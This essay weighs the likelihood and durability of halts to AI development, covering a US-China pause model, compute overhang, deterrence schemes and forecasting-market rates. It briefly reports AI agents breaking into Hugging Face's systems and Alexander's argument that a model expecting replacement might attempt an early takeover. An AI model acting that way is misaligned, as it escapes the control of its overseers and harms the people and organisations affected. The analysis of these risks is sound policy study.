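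Plan A would make one of the conditions worse. Its authors want other countries to catch up, but a rival that has caught up needs less time to get ahead. For two equal countries, Gan measures how long a cheat would need to gain a decisive lead. If that takes 12 months at the start of the pause, then after d months it takes:

w = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

After a year this gives 7.0 months, and cooperation ends soon afterwards, at month 12.4. After five years it gives about 16 days.

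Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates for illustration. He does not present the dates as forecasts of how long a treaty would last, or claim that a five-year pause is impossible. The dates also change with how dangerous he assumes AI to be. With catastrophe risks closer to the AI Futures Project's own, a race is so likely to end in disaster that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. When he makes AI much less dangerous, the threat is believable from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

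The model also differs from Plan A in two ways. Its pause begins when AI has just automated coding, well before it reaches the level of top human experts, so the dates do not carry over directly. More importantly, the follower's secret programme in the model benefits from the growing supply of chips. Its research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, so a hidden project of about that size is imaginable. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, as Plan A intends, the hidden stock would stop growing and so would no longer shorten breakout time. A country could still take over its declared data centres and use all the new chips at once. It could hardly do so in secret, so the other side would be warned early but would have very little time to respond.

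Kokotajlo's more general reply to the concern about covert projects is that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's companies, which have far more chips, to get there within months. That is a reason to slow down now, but the hidden project could still get there in two years.

### Compute overhang

The same growth in chips creates a danger even if nobody cheats. If the agreement collapses, perhaps because of a war over something else, every country resumes development with all the compute it has accumulated during the pause. In Kokotajlo's example, developers are one year from superintelligence when they agree to slow down in 2029. By 2033, with more chips and better methods, they might be one month away. A failed pause could then be worse than no pause, because people would have less time to react during the most dangerous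 stage.

One remedy is to slow the growth of compute. In Plan A, governments eventually let compute and robots double only once a year, mainly because they fear the social effects of faster growth. At that rate, compute would grow 32-fold over a five-year pause, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubled every six months. By Gan's formula for two equal countries, gaining a decisive lead after five years would then take about 2.4 months instead of 16 days.

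Capping chip production, as MIRI's treaty allows, would go further. With no net growth in compute, there would be little overhang, and breakout time would depend mainly on better algorithms. But Plan A relies on an economic boom to keep the public and governments on board, and that boom depends on new chips. According to thezvi, Plan A rejects a complete shutdown partly on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

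Instead, they want each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down. Chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. The arrangement resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but both sides would agree on the targets and design them to be easy to destroy without killing anyone.

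The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the threat is weaker than nuclear deterrence. A country that destroyed its rival's compute could expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy would run on AI, so it might not respond to a violation. Kokotajlo wants the losses to be high, so that governments do not use the threat in ordinary trade disputes. He thinks they would still act against a violation that could leave them powerless. However, the losses from acting grow every year as the economy depends more on AI, while breakout time gets shorter.

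Canadian voters might also refuse to host Chinese data centres in places chosen because they are easy to attack. Kokotajlo replies that some other country would host them in return for money and influence over AI.

### How far the two governments have come

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the United States, both sides agreed to that name. China said it valued the American use of the term, but its own statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two countries planned another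 exchange by November.

An incident channel could be useful if one country's agents broke into the other's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It could also give officials practice in sharing awkward information. But it does not limit what anyone may train or require either government to declare its chips.

China's willingness to go further probably depends on how it sees its own position. Estimates from ChinaTalk and Amodei put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese leaders don't worry much about losing control of AI and expect to win in the long run, which would give them little reason to bargain. He thinks they could change their minds if incidents like the one at Hugging Face frightened them, or if they concluded that America's advantage in chips would give it superintelligence first. This is an outsider's guess about a secretive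 government, but the second reason could apply even if China's leaders don't share American fears about safety.

It is also a problem for the idea that the United States should slow down first. China's leaders would have less reason to fear losing the race if American companies were already holding back. Kokotajlo's answer, as with the domestic rules, is that Chinese companies would slow down too. Gan's model supports this, since copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in it. However, Gan inferred that share from an assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring it.

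### Shared danger against mistrust

The argument for a deal is that both countries would lose if AI escaped human control, and that neither can pause for long alone. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A one-year pause lowers the risk to 29% if only the leader stops and to 27% if both countries do, so an agreement adds little in the first year. But a leader that paused alone for longer than that would lose its lead. An agreement lets the pause continue, and a joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7%.

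These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI safely can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%. An agreement would then need to make the slower country's AI safe too, which is a reason to share safety research.

Kokotajlo adds that leaders have reasons to want a deal even if they trust their engineers. A race could start a world war, and whoever controlled superintelligence might remove everyone else from power, including the president. He compares such cooperation to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. They were adversaries until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project even during the alliance. In about 100 war games that he and others have run, the American and Chinese players sometimes agreed to shut down AI, but usually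 after an AI had escaped control.

Friedman thinks Plan A confuses being able to inspect compliance with wanting to keep an agreement. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement after its leaders or relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the people who settle disputes, and each other's promises not to use inspections for spying.

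The last of these is the hardest to remove because AI has military uses. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. His game includes the financial cost of monitoring but not this danger. If generals believe that published training logs would expose weaknesses in their weapons, they have more reason to refuse monitoring than the model assumes, and even in the model, doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent any agreement.

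The two governments could manage their mistrust more easily if each began by tracing the chips on its own territory and only later showed its records to the other. Tracing would expose few secrets and would not require either government to trust the other. China would also need to have traced its chips to prove that it was complying with any later limit.

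## How likely each route is

Forecasters have estimated the probability of most routes to a halt. Some use Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Others trade on prediction markets such as Kalshi, which uses real money, and Manifold, which uses play money. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 13 cents, its traders are in effect giving the event a 13% chance. The forecasts range from 0.1% to 40%, largely because the questions differ. Some could be answered "yes" if a single company paused for a day, while others require an enforced agreement between great powers.

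### A winter or a plateau

The closest thing to a forecast of a technical plateau is Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* In January 2025 its 195 forecasters gave 29.5% to "AI-Fizzle", a world in which AI progress stalls well short of expectations. A shortage of money could cause a fizzle as easily as scientific obstacles could, so the figure also covers AI winters. The forecast also predates the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic.

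Forecasts of an ordinary funding winter are harder to find. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a post written soon after ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users, lists three likely causes: scaling might stop working, models might never cope with situations unlike their training data, or companies might run out of good data. It calls a winter not very likely, partly on the forecast that ChatGPT and similar models would be profitable within a year or two. The post was right about demand but too optimistic about profits, since OpenAI was still losing money in 2026.

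Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat, will humans deliberately cause* is a prediction market on whether people will deliberately cause an AI winter before 2030. In September 2025 the price was 24%, with 51 traders. First, polls in three wealthy countries, including the United States, must find that most people see AI as a threat to the human race. People must then deliberately cause a significant slowdown, which Manifold will judge "somewhat subjectively". A law that only slowed development might count.

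The best-known numbers for plateaus illustrate how the chance of human extinction, or something close to it, depends on one's assumptions, and are not forecasts. Cappelen and colleagues assign them to several invented characters. Each character gives a probability for a technical plateau, then one for a cultural plateau if there is no technical one. The last column shows the chance of at least one plateau, calculated from these two.

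| Imagined character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau, if no technical one | Either plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 33.5% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 99% |

The three philosophers do not say which character is right, and they consider a span of thousands of years, so their numbers are of almost no use for estimating the chance of a halt by 2035. Their method is more useful because it avoids counting the same future twice. For example, the pessimist's chance of a plateau is 19% rather than 20%, because a ban does not make a plateau more likely if the science has already failed.

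### A pause by one leading company

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether at least one of the three companies would pause all its training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. In June 2025 the forecast was 2.5%, with a typical range of 1–5%. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduces the rules, under which one company is enough and "the length of the pause does not matter".

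A forecast like this should fall as the deadline approaches, even if nobody changes their mind about the companies. To remove that effect, a probability p with t years left can be turned into a yearly rate:

rate = −ln(1 − p) / t

| Date | Forecasters | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 82 | 5% | about 4% |
| June 2025 | 85 | 2.5% | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 117 | 0.3% | about 1% |
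| November 2025 | 133 | 0.1% | under 1% |

The fall from 5% to 2.5% was due only to the passage of time. Between June and September, though, either forecasters came to think a pause was much less likely, or new forecasters with lower estimates joined.

None of the three companies is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline, so the question should have resolved No. An earlier Metaculus question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), on whether companies would pause a model after detecting dangerous capabilities, resolved No for all three in January 2025. These results do not prove that 2.5% was a good estimate. Manifold's traders at one point gave the large-run question a 12% chance, and an event that likely still fails to happen about seven times in eight.

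It is less clear whether the 2026 pauses would have met the question's wording. Fortune reported that in August OpenAI kept its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" on hold while smaller training continued. This resembled a size limit but applied only to reinforcement learning, while the question covers "all training runs". The September pause was closer because it covered training of OpenAI's most capable models. It would probably count if a judge accepted capability as a substitute for size and if the pause included pretraining, which OpenAI's statement leaves unclear.

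Anthropic's summer pause would not count because, according to Axios, it covered only some training environments. Its November delay might count if no other run of that size was under way, although Anthropic postponed a run rather than stopping one. A lenient judge could therefore have found two or three qualifying pauses within four months, while a strict judge could have found none.

Kalshi's market has a condition that is much easier to meet. Under the terms in *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In June 2026 the chance of this happening before 2027 was 13%, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's August pause seems to meet these terms easily. According to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, only about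 $27,000 had been traded by February, and traders had complained that the question was subjective. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* was priced at 25% in May, but only three people had traded.

After the break-ins, traders took pauses more seriously. On 10 October, Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had postponed a training run, but that run was not due until November, so the postponement might not have counted as a pause in October.

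The events of 2026 look less like a halt when the wording is stricter. Manifold listed a question for 2026 about a capabilities pause that lasts at least a month and is based on an agreement. None of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses qualify, because each company acted alone.

### A treaty or moratorium

In May 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with about 20 AI specialists and experienced forecasters. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts, which came from only five or six people per question. The median forecast was a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. Such a treaty would help with verification but would not by itself halt development.

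Workshop participants estimated a 15% chance of limits on training compute by 2027, a 7% chance of compulsory firmware to track chip use by 2028, and a 15% chance of compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting five months after the workshop, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

They were more hopeful about companies, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest would jointly commit to limiting the development or deployment of capabilities before 2027. With less than a month left, no three have done so. The White House accord sets no limit on capabilities. In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), 58 forecasters gave a similar statement before 2026 a 10% chance in June 2025, and the forecast had fallen to 0.5% by November.

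The workshop also imagined how a lasting pause might come about. Terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the public outcry leads to a treaty. China joins because the treaty controls its access to AI chips, and because it is at least five years behind in language models. The gap is now much smaller, at 6 to 12 months by recent estimates, so China has more to give up by stopping and could do more damage by cheating.

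Manifold's question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AI development* requires more than the workshop's treaty. It resolves yes only if governments adopt binding limits on frontier AI, with real enforcement, before 2034. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all take part, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing the limits on everyone else. The market probability was 23% in March 2026, but only nine people had traded.

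The blogger Scott Alexander is more optimistic. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he estimates a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks negotiations would have only a 15% chance of success if the United States sought an agreement today. China is behind and would benefit from extra time, but he has heard that it is difficult to negotiate with, and he expects the Trump administration to make mistakes. His long-run estimate is higher because a frightening accident, growing unease or a new American government could improve the odds.

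*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, a July 2026 newsletter post, includes reasons for a lower number. The post comes from a supporter of faster AI progress who had long doubted that governments would delay it, citing the failure to regulate social media, the economic rewards of AI, polarisation in Washington and competition with China. By July, the writer thought prediction markets might offer a hint of a slowdown, although all of these obstacles remained.

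### A halt after an accident

A halt caused by an accident requires both an accident and a strong enough response. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September or the arrival of COVID-19 did. The break-ins of 2026 would fall far short of that. One of his reasons is that most AI models can expect their developers to replace them before they could succeed in taking over. A model with that goal might therefore make an attempt that is likely to fail instead of waiting.

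The workshop participants put the chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 at 80%, but they set a low threshold. A disaster would qualify if it prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if such a catastrophe came first and 10% otherwise.

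That threefold difference is the most direct published estimate of how much an accident might matter. It comes from five or six people, and nobody has tested it. The participants thought limits would be more likely to fail than to pass even after a catastrophe.

Alexander's 40% must be an equally weighted average of the chance of a pause with a warning shot and the chance without one. If the chance without one were 15%, the chance with one would have to be 65%. He does not make this calculation, and he might put the chance without a warning shot above 15%, since governments can change. But anyone who accepts his 40% must expect either that a pause is fairly likely even without a disaster, or that governments would respond to a disaster much more firmly than they did after COVID-19.

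### When superintelligence might arrive

The chance of a halt depends on how much time is left before superintelligence arrives. Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would come earlier, and their definitions of it vary.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest expert survey, from April and May 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. People with outstanding forecasting records gave 2047. The definition is demanding, because the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

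The Metaculus estimate for AGI was May 2033 in December 2025, according to Manifold's list of questions for 2026, and October 2032 by July. Alexander's median estimate for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, with a one-in-four chance that it arrives by 2027. He expects it to take about four more years for AI to become obviously smarter than the best human minds in most fields, and adding the two medians gives 2038. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act.

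These differences depend mainly on recursive self-improvement. Alexander calls it one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows how fast research goes when there is far more AI talent than compute. Research could stall for lack of chips or accelerate sharply. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Halts against a deadline

The forecasts of halts are easier to compare as yearly rates.

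| Event | Who forecast it, and when | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately cause an AI winter before 2030 | 51 traders on Manifold, September 2025 | 24% | about 6% |
| A leading company pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 85 forecasters on Metaculus, June 2025 | 2.5% | about 5% |
| A leading company pauses any AI research before 2027 | Traders on Kalshi, June 2026 | 13% | about 25% |
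| US-China treaty on transparency by 2030 | 5–6 people at the workshop described by Aldred, May 2023 | 16% | 2–3% |
| Enforced international moratorium before 2034 | 9 traders on Manifold, March 2026 | 23% | about 3% |

AI development has never halted, so none of these rates comes from counting past halts. The forecasts for company pauses have the most evidence, since companies have now paused several times. The other three are almost entirely judgement.

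Suppose that three routes to a halt have constant rates of 3%, 4% and 2% a year, and that superintelligence arrives at a rate of 15%. These numbers are invented, though the halt rates are similar to those in the table. In any short period, the odds that a halt begins rather than that superintelligence arrives are 9 to 15. The odds never change, so the chance that a halt comes first is the sum of the halt rates, H, divided by that sum plus the arrival rate, a:

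H / (H + a) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15) = 37.5%

With arrival at 30% a year, the chance falls to 23%. The next table changes only the arrival date.

| Arrival rate per year | Even chance of superintelligence by | Chance that a halt begins first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | spring 2029 | 23% |
| 15% | mid-2031 | 37.5% |
| 6% | mid-2038 | 60% |
| 3% | early 2050 | 75% |

Two people who agree about politics, investors and accidents can therefore still give a halt very different chances because they expect superintelligence at different times. Under the formula, slowdowns are also more valuable than they seem by themselves. Halving the arrival rate raises the chance of a halt from 37.5% to 54.5%, as much as doubling every halt rate would.

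A constant arrival rate is unrealistic, because superintelligence is much less likely to arrive next month than in a given month a few years from now. Suppose it cannot arrive for three years and then has a 30% chance of arriving each year. A halt has a 24% chance of beginning in the first three years. If it doesn't, it still has a 23% chance of beginning before superintelligence arrives, which brings the overall chance of a halt to 41%. The overall chance would be only 23% if the 30% arrival rate applied from the start.

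### How the routes affect one another

The formula also treats the routes as independent, but one can trigger another. The break-ins prompted the employees' letter of July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. The companies were also dealing with their own accidents, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the pauses.

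One route can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They argue that preventing an accident can also prevent the ban it would have caused. They suggest preparing to use the accidents that happen anyway, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident is certain to do harm but may not lead to a ban. Alexander similarly worries that a badly designed pause could calm public opposition to AI without slowing development much.

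The most important factor is whether halts are more likely when AI is advancing slowly or quickly. If people are equally likely to be alarmed, with halts beginning at a rate of 15% a year, or complacent, with a rate of 3%, the average rate is 9%.

If progress is slower in the alarmed world, with superintelligence arriving at a rate of 5% a year there and 25% a year in the other world, a halt comes first 75% of the time in the alarmed world and 11% of the time in the other, an average of 43%. If rapid progress is what alarms people, the two arrival rates are swapped, and the chance that a halt comes first is 37.5% in both worlds.

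The two cases have similar averages, but in the first the routes are much less useful as backups for one another, because all of them are weak when progress is fast and a halt is most urgent. Alexander leans towards the first case because he thinks longer timelines and more warning shots make a pause more likely. The events of 2026 give some support to the second, since rapid progress produced agents capable of breaking into Hugging Face.

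A funding winter would delay superintelligence and give governments more time to agree on a ban. But it would also make the danger look remote, and few politicians would put much effort into restraining AI companies that were going bankrupt.

### Whether a halt would last

All these figures are for the chance that a halt begins. Most halts end, and temporary halts can only postpone superintelligence. In the example with arrival at 15%, an average of 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6 halts would begin before it arrived. If each lasted D years, the average delay would be 0.6 × D years, which is less than four weeks for six-week halts and three years for five-year halts. Developers could make up part of that delay if they resumed with a compute overhang.

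To find the chance of a permanent halt, count only the halts that would never end. If one in three were permanent, their combined rate would be 3% a year and the chance that one came before superintelligence would be:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.15) = 16.7%

If only one in ten were permanent, the chance would be 5.7%. The difference between these answers depends entirely on how long halts last, which the forecasts mostly leave out.

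We have better evidence about how long a halt would last than about how likely one is to begin. OpenAI's main pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, the biologists' moratorium lasted seven months, and the AI winters lasted years without stopping the best work. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, voluntarily or under compulsion, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Axios also reports that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look safest while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.

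Alexander thinks a well-designed US-China pause could buy 20 to 50 years. He means a monitored slowdown more than a complete stop, because improving technology would eventually let small groups elsewhere race ahead. No past restraint on AI has lasted nearly that long, so his estimate depends on his judgement of institutions that do not exist yet. He also guesses that over a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance each of destroying itself through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social collapse. If these risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 14%, not far below the 20% risk he attributes to AI. He still favours a pause, partly because it might not last 30 years, and he considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.
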